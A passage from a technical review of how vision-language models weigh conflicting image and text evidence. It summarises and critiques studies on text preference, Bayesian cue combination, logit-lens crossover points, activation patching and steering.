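| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

"Blind faith" describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well but Claude Sonnet poorly. How well it describes Qwen2-VL-7B depends on the task, since the model almost completely ignored false brand names but usually followed false text about mathematics. The ratio also sometimes understates the loss of accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs fell from 86% to 51%, although its ratio was only 29%. Some of that loss probably comes from answers that followed neither the image nor the text, which the ratio leaves out.

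Deng and colleagues then varied the instructions, the model size and the order of the inputs. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image rather than the text lowered its average text preference ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. The ratio fell further with a larger language model, from 86% for photographs in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to 68% in the 34-billion-parameter version. In Phi3.5, placing the text before the image increased the preference for text. The researchers suspect a positional bias inherited from the language model. With this order, the image tokens can also draw on the text.

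Each model's certainty was also measured when it had only the image or only the text. When a model was certain about one source and uncertain about the other, it mostly followed the one it was certain about. When it was uncertain about both, it often gave an answer that matched neither. This suggests that even the models with a strong preference for text weigh the two sources to some extent.

The researchers suggest that the preference for text comes partly from training. Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M image-text examples. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the model's expected error includes the term ε · M/(N+M) for text-only data and ε · N/(N+M) for image-text data, where ε is an error that arises from training on both kinds. If there is nine times as much text-only data, these terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε. But a higher upper bound does not guarantee a larger error,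 and a model that is worse at image-text tasks need not follow the text when it conflicts with the image.

The evidence that training can change the preference is stronger. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text raised its accuracy on questions about photographs from 29% to 71% when the accompanying passage was false. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 88%, so it became slightly worse at using helpful text.

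### Harder problems and a shift towards the image

Most of the false passages in this experiment stated or clearly implied an answer. In *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025), models often had to do more work to get an answer from the text. One task gave five models a drawing of a network and a table of its links, and asked whether two points were connected. The researchers altered the table so that it gave the opposite answer to the drawing. To separate a model's preference for image or text from a lack of ability, they measured preference only on problems that the model had solved when the two sources agreed.

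When the network had few links, the models tended to follow the table. With 32 links or more, most models relied only on the drawing. The models shifted in a similar way when they had to find the roots of a polynomial (the points where its curve crosses zero) from a formula and a plot that disagreed. They strongly favoured the formula for polynomials of degree 1 and increasingly favoured the plot from degree 2 upwards.

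The task's design helps explain this, because the plots marked the roots in red and a model could read them off without solving anything. Solving the formula becomes much harder as the degree rises, while reading four marked points is only a little harder than reading one. Models may therefore shift towards the image because the text becomes less useful, rather than because they generally favour images on hard problems.

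The pattern had exceptions. Every model favoured the text overall when deciding whether a function was convex or concave, and difficulty had no consistent effect on the two Qwen models in that task. On hard science questions, the models relied less on the text, but many of their answers were simply wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measure preference as the percentage of image answers minus the percentage of text answers. It ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 percentage points across models and tasks, so a single figure for all VLMs would mean little.

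The researchers also asked each model which source would be easier to use. Stronger models' replies usually matched the source they had followed, while weaker models often based their replies on the general type of task instead of the particular example. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers measure its confidence more directly than these replies do.

### Models that favour the image

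*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied ten omni-modal models, which process audio as well as images and text. Each of the 1,000 test cases combined a sentence, a picture and a sound that represented different things, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument. The model had to choose which of three labels best described what the case was "mainly about".

When given a picture, text and audio together, eight of the ten models chose the picture's label more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the text's label in only 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text's label in 52% of cases. Audio had little influence on any of them. Yet when the researchers removed the audio, all ten models favoured the picture over the text, including the two that had previously favoured the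 text. A model's preference between two sources can apparently depend on what else is in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues contrast this with the text dominance reported for older VLMs and describe a shift in how newer models behave. Some of their models are much more recent than any that Deng and colleagues tested, but they also used a different question. They asked what an example is mainly about, which isn't a fact that either source could get wrong, and a model might treat a picture as the subject and a short sentence as its caption. Researchers would need to give old and new models the same test to show that the models have changed.

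Yan and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each model's choice from its activations at the last token position. In the first 30% of layers, the probes' accuracy was between about 30% and 55%, where chance is 33%. Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Because the probes used only the last token position, the choice could already be determined in earlier layers at other positions.

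The same probes helped predict errors on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture. In three models, the probe's estimate that the model was relying on the text separated false reports of absent objects from correct answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.99. The signal therefore generalizes to a different task, but this is still a correlation.

### Relative uncertainty

The studies so far differ in their questions, texts and pictures, so they can't show whether a model follows the text because it favours text or because the text is easier to use. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with the coloured shapes described earlier, which let them vary the difficulty of the picture and the text independently.

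They measured the model's uncertainty about each source as the entropy of its answer when it had only that source:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over every word y in the vocabulary, and p(y) is the probability of that word as the answer. Entropy is close to zero when one word has nearly all the probability and rises as the probability spreads. If H_T is the entropy with the text alone and H_V the entropy with the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

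ΔH = 2(H_T − H_V) / (H_T + H_V)

The value lies between −2 and 2, and it is negative when the model is more certain about the text. For example, entropies of 0.3 for the text and 0.9 for the image give 2 × (−0.6) / 1.2 = −1.

In all six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the share of text-following answers fell steadily as ΔH rose. The curves had similar shapes but different positions. Zhang and colleagues call the value of ΔH at which a model follows each source equally often its balance point, and they treat it as the model's inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 would lean towards the image, because it would follow the text half the time only when its entropy for the text was as low as a third of its entropy for the image.

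The Qwen models had negative balance points, while the LLaVA models had balance points close to zero or positive. This helps explain why Qwen models mostly followed the image and LLaVA models mostly followed the text, even though most of the models were less uncertain about the text on average. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but it was also less uncertain about the images relative to the text. The balance points show that, at equal relative uncertainty, Qwen2.5-VL favoured the image more strongly.

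ΔH has a weakness because it depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same ΔH as 0.5 and 1.5, though the model is almost certain about both sources in the first case and unsure about both in the second. When the researchers split the data by total entropy, the downward curve appeared in both halves, but the balance points moved closer to zero in the uncertain half. The inherent preference is therefore not fully independent of the model's overall uncertainty.

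Zhang and colleagues then used the logit lens to track which answer led at each layer. They counted an oscillation each time the lead switched between the image answer and the text answer. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 oscillations when ΔH was within 0.5 of the balance point and 0.71 otherwise. A control in which the text described a different shape produced few oscillations, for example an average of 0.35 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the extra oscillations depend on a conflict about the target.

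The researchers interpret the oscillations as hesitation and as the mechanism behind the mixed answers near the balance point. A simpler possible explanation is that each layer adds a little evidence for one colour or the other, so when the two logits are almost equal, small additions often change which is higher. This would produce the oscillations without a separate process of hesitation.

### Adding up the evidence

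A smooth shift from one source to the other could mean that the model follows whichever source it is more certain about and ignores the other, or that it adds the evidence from both. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tests these possibilities with a method from research on human perception. Psychologists first described one sense as dominating another when the two conflict, then found that blurring what people see can change which sense dominates. Models of perception that weight each sense's evidence by its reliability explained both results.

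Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts: 1,000 about documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. The document and photograph conflicts reuse the false passages from Deng and colleagues. Barua's team blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0% to 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, also at six levels. Combining the blur and word-replacement levels gave 36 versions of each conflict. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

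For each conflict, let a_T be the answer that the text supports and a_V the answer that the image supports. The preference score is

s = log [P(a_T | t, v) / P(a_V | t, v)]

where t is the text and v is the image. The question is part of the prompt throughout, so the notation leaves it out. A positive score favours the text answer, a negative score favours the image answer, and 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into the probability of the text answer when only these two are possible.

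Bayes' rule gives the probability of the text answer as

P(a_T | t, v) = P(t, v | a_T) · P(a_T) / P(t, v)

The image answer has the same denominator, which cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm leaves

s = log [P(t, v | a_T) / P(t, v | a_V)] + π0

where π0 = log [P(a_T) / P(a_V)] is the model's preference between the two answers before it has either source. For a question about the colour of the sky, π0 would probably favour "blue" over "grey".

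The first assumption is that the model treats the text and the image as independent evidence once the answer is fixed. Then P(t, v | a) = P(t | a) · P(v | a) for either answer, and the logarithm of the product becomes a sum:

s = e_T + e_V + π0

Here e_T = log [P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V)] is the evidence from the text, and e_V is the same quantity for the image. e_V is usually negative because the image normally supports a_V.

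Both terms have to be inferred from the model's preferences when it is given one source at a time. With the text alone, Bayes' rule gives a score of s_T = e_T + π0, so e_T = s_T − π0. Likewise, with the image alone, e_V = s_V − π0. The researchers measured the prior preference, π0, by giving the model only the question. Subtracting π0 from each score keeps it from counting three times, once with each source and once on its own.

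The second assumption is that a model may give each source more or less weight than an ideal observer would, and that these weights stay the same from one example to the next. This gives the final rule:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π0

If both weights are 1, this rule is the same as the previous one. If β_T/β_V is above 1, the model gives more weight to a unit of text evidence than to a unit of image evidence. e_T and e_V capture differences in reliability between examples, so a blurred picture has a smaller e_V but the same β_V.

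### Testing the rule against alternatives

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights separately for each model and dataset, using only conditions in which at least one source was intact. They then used the rule to predict the scores for new examples in which both sources were degraded. The predictions accounted for roughly 69% to 86% of the variation in the scores (R² of 0.69 to 0.86).

They compared the rule with four others. One uses only the score from the source with the stronger preference, and another adds the evidence from both with equal weights of 1. A third adds an interaction term, β_I e_T e_V, which lets the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence. The last drops the restrictions on the prior and can give it any weight. Averaged over the three datasets, the R² values were:

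| Model | Stronger source only | Equal weights | Fitted weights | With interaction | Free prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.866 |

The fitted rule does much better than a rule that follows the stronger source, which Barua and colleagues take as evidence that the models combine both sources. The comparison is a little uneven because the fitted rule has two adjustable weights and the stronger-source rule has none. The equal-weights rule also has none, and it beats the stronger-source rule by only about 0.03 in three of the four models.

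A random forest provides a better test because it can learn switching rules and interactions. Given the same three measurements and trained on all 36 conditions, it improved R² over the fitted rule by at most 0.015. If the vision-language models mostly switched to the stronger source, the improvement should have been larger.

The interaction term improved R² by at most 0.001, so the effect of the text hardly depended on what the image supported, as the first assumption predicts. This also fits the earlier point that a model can resolve a conflict without detecting it. Letting the prior's weight vary made little difference either, but it revealed one departure from Bayes' rule, which gives the prior a weight of 1. In Qwen3.5-4B, the weight was only 0.53 to 0.66.

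In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the weights still work when the evidence deteriorates in a different way. They blacked out a growing share of the images' pixels instead of blurring them, and used fluent passages that gave progressively weaker support for the text answer instead of inserting random words. They measured e_T and e_V again but kept the old weights. The R² was between 0.68 and 0.85, and for every model it was within 0.021 of the value from newly fitted weights. If the original weights had only captured how a model reacts to blur or random words, they should have transferred less well.

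### Following the text while weighting the image more

Because the rule separates the amount of evidence from its weight, a model can give the image more weight and still follow the text. Suppose π0 = 0, β_T = 0.6, β_V = 1 and e_V = −2. If the text evidence is e_T = 3, the score is

s = 0.6 × 3 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = −0.2

and the text answer has a probability of 45%. If a clearer passage doubles the text evidence to 6, the score becomes

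s = 0.6 × 6 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 1.6

and the probability rises to 83%. The weights have not changed, and the image still counts for more per unit of evidence. In this example, the two answers are level when e_T is about 3.3. With equal weights, they would be level at 2.

With intact inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence in every model and dataset. The passages stated an answer, while the models had to infer the image's answer from the pixels. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the image, which partly or fully offset the text's advantage. Gemma3-4B followed the text more often, but it weighted the two roughly equally, with text-to-image ratios of 0.96 to 1.27.

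Qwen3.5-4B gives the image more weight than the text on both documents and real-world scenes, but its preference differs between the two datasets. Its text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as its image evidence for documents and 2.88 times as strong for scenes. Weighting reduced these ratios to 0.95 and 1.94, so the model leaned towards the image on documents and the text on scenes. Slightly blurring the documents reversed its preference on them, probably because the small print became unreadable.

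This could explain why the studies conflict. Deng and colleagues used passages that gave strong, direct evidence, so many models followed the text. In the polynomial task, a harder formula probably weakened the text evidence while the marked plot stayed easy to read. But the weights might also change with difficulty, and nobody has measured e_T and e_V across those problems to find out. The image preferences that Yan and colleagues found could come from stronger image evidence, a larger image weight or both.

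The estimates of bias don't fully agree either. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL favoured the image with coloured shapes. Barua and colleagues found that, for photographs and real-world scenes, the 3-billion-parameter version gave the text about 1.4 times the weight of the image, while the 7-billion version weighted them almost equally. Zhang and colleagues measured a balance point and Barua and colleagues a ratio of weights, on different tasks, so neither result refutes the other. It would still be unwise to treat either estimate as a fixed property of the model.

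### Forced choices and unexplained weights

The cue-combination rule predicts a choice between two answers that the researchers supply. It does not cover any other response, including a statement that the sources disagree. A score can therefore show a clear preference between two answers that the model would almost never give in that form. In one check on Gemma3-4B, the two supplied answers initially had a median combined probability of about 0.00000003 at the first token where they differed, partly because the model gave a higher probability to a capitalised "No" than to the supplied "no". Starting the reply with "The answer is" raised the figure to about 0.6, and the researchers used this opening in Gemma's tests.

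Barua and colleagues also let the models reason before choosing between the two answers in a multiple-choice format. When a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the answer letters, that choice agreed with the sign of s 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement was higher when s was far from zero. These figures exclude the 20% to 25% of cases in which the choice changed with the letters.

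The rule has also been tested only on small models. In follow-up tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma3-12B, its R² was 0.76 to 0.87. The researchers never varied the prior independently of the text and image, so the rule remains untested on cases such as blue strawberries, where the main conflict is with the model's stored knowledge.

The weights are fitted to the data rather than predicted by the theory. A low β_T could mean that attention heads carry less information from the text when an image is present, or that later layers reduce the text's effect on the answer. The evidence terms are similarly ambiguous, since a weak e_V could mean either that the network lost the relevant detail or that it failed to use it.

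## Whether the image evidence is lost or overruled

When a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow", the image encoder, the connector or an early layer of the language model may have lost the colour before it could affect the answer. Alternatively, the colour may have reached the layers that form the answer, where the stored link between bananas and yellow outweighed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know where in the network the colour information should be at each stage.

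### Two routes to the answer

The attention knockouts by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues suggested that image evidence reaches the answer through the question words. In the lowest layers, most of the damage came from cutting the links to those words from patches that do not show the object in the question. Information about the whole picture therefore seems to reach the question words first, and information about the relevant object later. The logit lens showed the probability of the right answer rising from near zero to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers, around where this transfer finished.

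There is also a more direct route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, asked the same question about two pictures with different answers. They then copied the activations at the question words from one run into the other, at every layer. The image tokens now supported one answer and the question words another, so the output showed which of them the last position was reading. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer followed the question words in these shares of cases:

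| Task | Simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where a single object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

In the remaining cases, the answer followed the image tokens. When naming an object, the model read the image tokens late in the network and did not use the copy of the image evidence at the question words. For relations between objects, the evidence moved to the question words in the middle layers, and replacing the image tokens after that had no effect. Evidence about a single object's position took either route, perhaps because the model first has to find the object in a cluttered photograph. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions behaved similarly.

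Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the question words. This may partly explain why Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found so little direct reading. Three of their six question types listed the alternatives, as in "wood or metal?", and the only type with a slight direct flow was an open question. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) provides evidence for the route through the question words in spatial questions. In ten models, patching the direction at the word naming the object had roughly ten times the effect of patching along the wrong axis or at another word.

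The routes can also substitute for each other. When Salazar and colleagues blocked all attention from the last position to the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B named objects as accurately as before. They also replaced the picture with random noise and restored only the question words' activations from the real picture, and the model still correctly named 82% of the objects in natural images. The question words therefore hold a usable copy of the evidence even when the model does not normally use it, and a knockout can fail to reveal the route a model normally uses.

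The results are less clear for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Patching suggested that it also reads shapes directly from the image tokens, but cutting the links from the image to the question words lowered its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. The question words may need some image input before the model can later read shapes from the image tokens, or the knockout may have damaged the model more generally. The experiments also left out the prompt's special tokens, such as the marker that opens the reply, which may carry some of the evidence.

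Salazar and colleagues did not test questions about colour. Asking for the colour of a single banana is most like naming an object, so the colour information would probably stay at the image tokens until late in the network.

### How late the model reads the image

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that PaliGemma-3B's early layers process the text while the image tokens barely change, and its late layers then retrieve the image evidence. They copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the output probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.20 when they replaced the image tokens' activations and 34.23 when they replaced the text tokens' activations.

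The large gap is hard to interpret because the text tokens included the last position, from which the model computes its answer. Overwriting that position with an early activation was almost certain to ruin the output. The low figure for the image tokens could mean either that they had hardly changed or that the model had already read the relevant information from them by layer 15. Copying the early image activations into the middle layers instead gave a divergence of 0.89, which suggests that the model does at least some of this reading there.

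The researchers also report that the last position gives image tokens little attention until the final layers. But they averaged the weights per token, and PaliGemma has 1,024 image tokens. An average weight of 0.0009, near the top of the range before the late peak, would add up to 92% of all attention. The peak of 0.0013 would exceed 100%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

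Removing the 20 attention heads that attend most to the image cut the share of captions that another model judged accurate from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. With only 5 or 10 heads removed, accuracy on questions rose to 72%. PaliGemma may well read the image late, but Salazar and colleagues' patches are better evidence for late reading in general.

### Where blue overtakes yellow

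Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the largest test of the two explanations, on ten models that they describe as having 7 to 72 billion parameters, although the language model in their version of BLIP-2 has only 2.7 billion. They used 493 pictures of recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset by Golovanevsky and colleagues. They applied the logit lens at the last position to look for the crossover, the first layer at which the image's colour overtakes the object's usual colour and stays ahead in the next layer.

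| Model | Average crossover, share of depth | Image colour ahead at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% |

A model that crosses over earlier does not necessarily favour the image more often at the end. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over much later than LLaVA-NeXT but favoured the image colour more often. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models cross over earlier. This is true of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but the larger LLaVA-1.5 model crossed over later than the smaller one, at 52% of depth instead of 42%, with the same final result.

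They also ran the test on 727 pictures in which two objects have swapped their usual sizes. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B crossed over earlier for size than for colour, which they take as a sign of separate pathways for the two attributes. But when they asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement with the original results was only 48% to 54%. The models may have been reacting to keywords, so the size results are weak evidence for separate pathways.

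The colour may still be encoded at the image tokens, where a logit lens at the last position can't detect it, so a late crossover isn't evidence of poor vision.

### Encoding in successes and failures

If lost evidence causes the errors, the colour should be harder to find in the activations when the model fails. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the recoloured picture and the original, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and measured the distance between the two activations:

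d = ‖h(blue) − h(yellow)‖

They took this measurement three quarters of the way to the crossover, then divided each model's average distance in successes by its average in failures. The ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models, and in three of the other four, the distance was larger in failures. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a ratio of 1.20, fitted the idea that the image evidence is lost in failures.

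The linear probes gave the same result. A tenth of the way through the network, their AUC was already 0.865 for LLaVA-NeXT and between 0.939 and 1.000 for the other six models listed. The probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between successes and failures. Across 3,451 pooled cases from seven models, the strength of the encoding predicted whether a model would succeed with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than chance.

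This is decent evidence that the models do not simply lose the colour, but each measurement has a weakness. The distance d includes every difference between the two activations, not just the one in colour. The probes seem to distinguish altered pictures from originals rather than blue from green, so they could partly rely on an object looking unnatural. For LLaVA-NeXT, the probe's average confidence was about 0.52 in both groups, which is too low for the comparison to mean much.

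The pooled prediction also has a scale problem. Average distances differed by a factor of 47 between models, largely because the models use vectors of different lengths. If the prediction used raw distances, it mostly compared models with each other, which could hide a relationship within each model. The ratios avoid this because they compare each model only with itself.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two logits at the final layer predicts success, but encoding strength does not. Across the seven smaller models, the average gap had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the success rate, compared with 0.198 for encoding strength.

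But the gap, which is the logit of the image colour minus the logit of the usual colour at the final layer, is almost the same measure as success. The researchers count an example as a success when the gap is above zero, so they are correlating the average gap with the share of examples in which it is positive. A strong correlation is close to automatic and doesn't show what made the gap large. The low correlation for encoding is also uninformative, since with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

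### Why InternVL2 scores both 58% and 83.6%

In the crossover analysis, InternVL2-8B favours the image colour in 58% of cases, but its accuracy before steering is 83.6%. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. The 58% comes from comparing the two colours' logits at the last position for all 493 examples. The 83.6% was measured on 293 of those examples, apparently by scoring the model's written answers.

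The difference in samples can't explain the gap between the two figures. If both measured the same thing, the model would have had about 286 successes across all the examples, 245 of them among the 293. That would leave only 41 successes among the other 200, or about 20%, and a random split would almost never produce such a difference. The patching experiment gives a third figure, which is consistent with the higher score. In that experiment, 63% of all answers flipped. Those flips made up 79% of the answers that had originally matched the image, so about 80% of all answers must have matched it.

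The likely reason is that the two methods apply to different words in the reply. For InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the image colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the final layer, so the next word was not going to be a colour. The reply may have begun with something like "The banana is", in which case comparing "blue" and "yellow" at the start is a poor guide to which one the model will write a few words later.

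This also affects the comparison of successes and failures. For InternVL2, the researchers compared 281 successes with 212 failures, which matches the lower score. At an accuracy of 83.6%, the model would have given only about 80 wrong answers in 493 cases. More than half of the supposed failures were therefore probably correct answers, so it is not surprising that the encoding looked the same in both groups. The problem is smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scores 75% by logits and 88.4% by accuracy. The ratios are more convincing for models whose two scores are closer, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B (91% and 86%), but that is also the model with stronger encoding in its successes.

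### Patching one group of tokens at a time

To find out where the model reads the colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. They did this for 100 examples in each of nine models, at a layer close to the crossover. These percentages of answers changed from the image colour to the usual colour:

| Model | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens |
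|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| InternVL2-26B | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

Replacing every token makes the rest of the network repeat the run with the yellow banana, as explained in the methods section. The first column therefore mostly shows how often a model answers "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one. The researchers stress that none of the 900 patches changed an answer from the usual colour to the image colour. This would be expected, because such a change requires a model that answers "yellow" for the blue banana and "blue" for the yellow one.

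In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image tokens was nearly as effective as replacing everything, so the later layers of those models were still getting the colour from the image tokens. Replacing the text tokens had almost no effect. Salazar and colleagues found the same pattern for naming objects.

Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B are partial exceptions. In about a quarter of the Qwen2-VL examples, replacing all the tokens flipped the answer, but replacing only the image tokens did not. Other positions must already have held enough evidence for blue to keep the answer unchanged. Replacing only the text tokens didn't flip the answer either, so the evidence in either place may have been enough on its own.

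Patching the last token flipped only 0% to 1% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this standard method fails in VLMs because the image evidence is spread over many tokens. The choice of layer matters just as much. In the three models for which they give the patched layer, that layer was one to two layers below the average crossover, so the layers above it could still read blue from the image tokens.

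The experiment also provides little evidence about the errors it was meant to explain, because an answer can flip from "blue" to "yellow" only if the model originally got it right. The patches show that correct answers depend on the image tokens, but not why the model ignores those tokens when it wrongly answers "yellow". A more direct test would start with wrong answers and look for a patch that corrects them without adding new information about the colour.

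### Small gains from steering

Steering does start from the errors. For the two methods described earlier, adding an average difference and adjusting selected features, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the best layer for each model:

| Model | Accuracy before | With the average difference | With selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% (layer 12) | 88.1% (layer 4) |
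| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% (layer 3) | 87.4% (layer 3) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% (layer 6) | 90.4% (layer 3) |

The gains range from 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The better method removed only 14% to 29% of each model's errors. Some of the gains could also be due to chance. In LLaVA-1.5, adding the average difference corrected six answers and spoiled two, and eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The researchers tried several layers and strengths, so if they chose the best ones on the same 293 examples, the true gains are probably smaller.

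In InternVL2, the gain from adding the average difference was largest at layer 3, then fell to 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13 and to zero at layer 19. The advantage of early layers is less clear in LLaVA-1.5, where this method worked best at layer 12, just before the average crossover at 13.5.

Successful steering doesn't show that the stored answer had overruled the colour in the image. Strengthening the image signal in an early layer would also help if that signal were only a little weak. The accuracy figures cover only recoloured objects, so it is unclear whether the same steering would make a model misreport the colour of an ordinary banana.

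### Encoded evidence that models use unreliably

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for lost evidence by redrawing pictures from a model's activations. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs from the image tokens at the final layer, then gave it the tokens for animals with the wrong number of legs. Two people counted the legs and found the altered number in 93.4% of the pictures redrawn from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. All three models had scored close to zero when asked about these animals. In a smaller test with recoloured objects, 94% to 98% of the redrawn pictures had the right colour.

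The generator was not trained on any altered animals, so it is unlikely to have invented the extra legs. But it can redraw five legs patch by patch even if the model never counted them, so the leg-count errors may have a third explanation, that the picture is intact but the model never works out the number. Colour is a simpler case because the model doesn't have to count or compare anything.

Li and colleagues then asked whether people can control which source a model uses. They assembled 3,049 examples about colour, size, number, weight, and places or times, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They tested six models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Each model answered each question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model preferred the right answer both times.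 A model that disregarded the instruction would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 25%.

| Condition | Both correct | Follows the image when told to | Ignores the image when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 14.7% | 45.7% | 68.9% |
| Steering with the learned vector | 37.7% | 54.7% | 77.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 52.7% | 62.5% | 88.4% |

The first row shows that the instructions had little effect. The original models switched between the image answer and the stored answer as instructed in only 14.7% of cases. Subtracting this from each of the other two figures leaves 31% of cases in which they preferred the image answer under both instructions and 54% in which they preferred the stored answer under both. The models therefore erred in both directions rather than always favoring stored knowledge.

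The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples about places and times only. Control also improved on the other topics, most of all on colour, less on number, and hardly at all on weight, which the model has to infer from a picture of a balance scale. Because such narrow training was enough to improve control over colour, the original models probably already had usable colour evidence.

They then copied the outputs of the attention sublayers at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. This moved the answer towards the other source in all six models. The layers that mattered formed a band in the middle to upper part of each network, and the widest band covered layers 10 to 21 of Qwen3.5-4B. Last-token patching worked here, but the experiment differed from that of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues in two ways. The researchers replaced attention outputs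 over several layers, and their two runs differed in the instruction rather than the picture. They could do this only in the fine-tuned models, because the original models followed both instructions too rarely. The original models may not use the same layers.

For steering, Li and colleagues learned a single direction u of length 1 and replaced the activation's component along it with a fixed number c:

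h → h − (u · h)u + cu

One value of c pushes the model towards the image and another towards stored knowledge. The researchers applied this to the original models, without any instruction in the prompt, and raised the share of examples with both answers correct from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered the share to 5.9%, so the gain was specific to the learned direction, u. However, they trained u to change the answer, and do not claim that the original models use it.

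A comparison with text complicates the idea that models see well but use the evidence badly. When a sentence stated the same fact as the picture, the original models followed it 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the picture. They were about equally good at ignoring either one (69.5% and 68.9%). The gap depended heavily on the task. For colour, the models got both answers right in 49.1% of cases with the sentence and 32.8% with the picture. For number, the figures were 60.4% and 2.8%. A sentence states the number, but with a picture the model has to count. A stored answer overruling the image evidence is therefore a more plausible explanation for errors on the blue banana than for errors on the animal with an extra leg.

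## Detecting that image and text disagree

A model may represent both the blue of a circle and the word "red" in its caption without representing that the two conflict. Researchers use "detection" for three different findings, each of which needs its own test.

The weakest claim about detection is that the disagreement is decodable, meaning that a probe can distinguish conflicting inputs from agreeing ones using only the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this signal, so that adding or removing it changes the model's behavior. A third is that the model's output mentions the disagreement, either when asked or unprompted. If it does so reliably, some internal difference between conflicting and agreeing inputs must affect the output. The reverse doesn't hold, because a decodable signal may affect nothing, and a signal that changes the answer may never lead the model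 to write that the caption is wrong.

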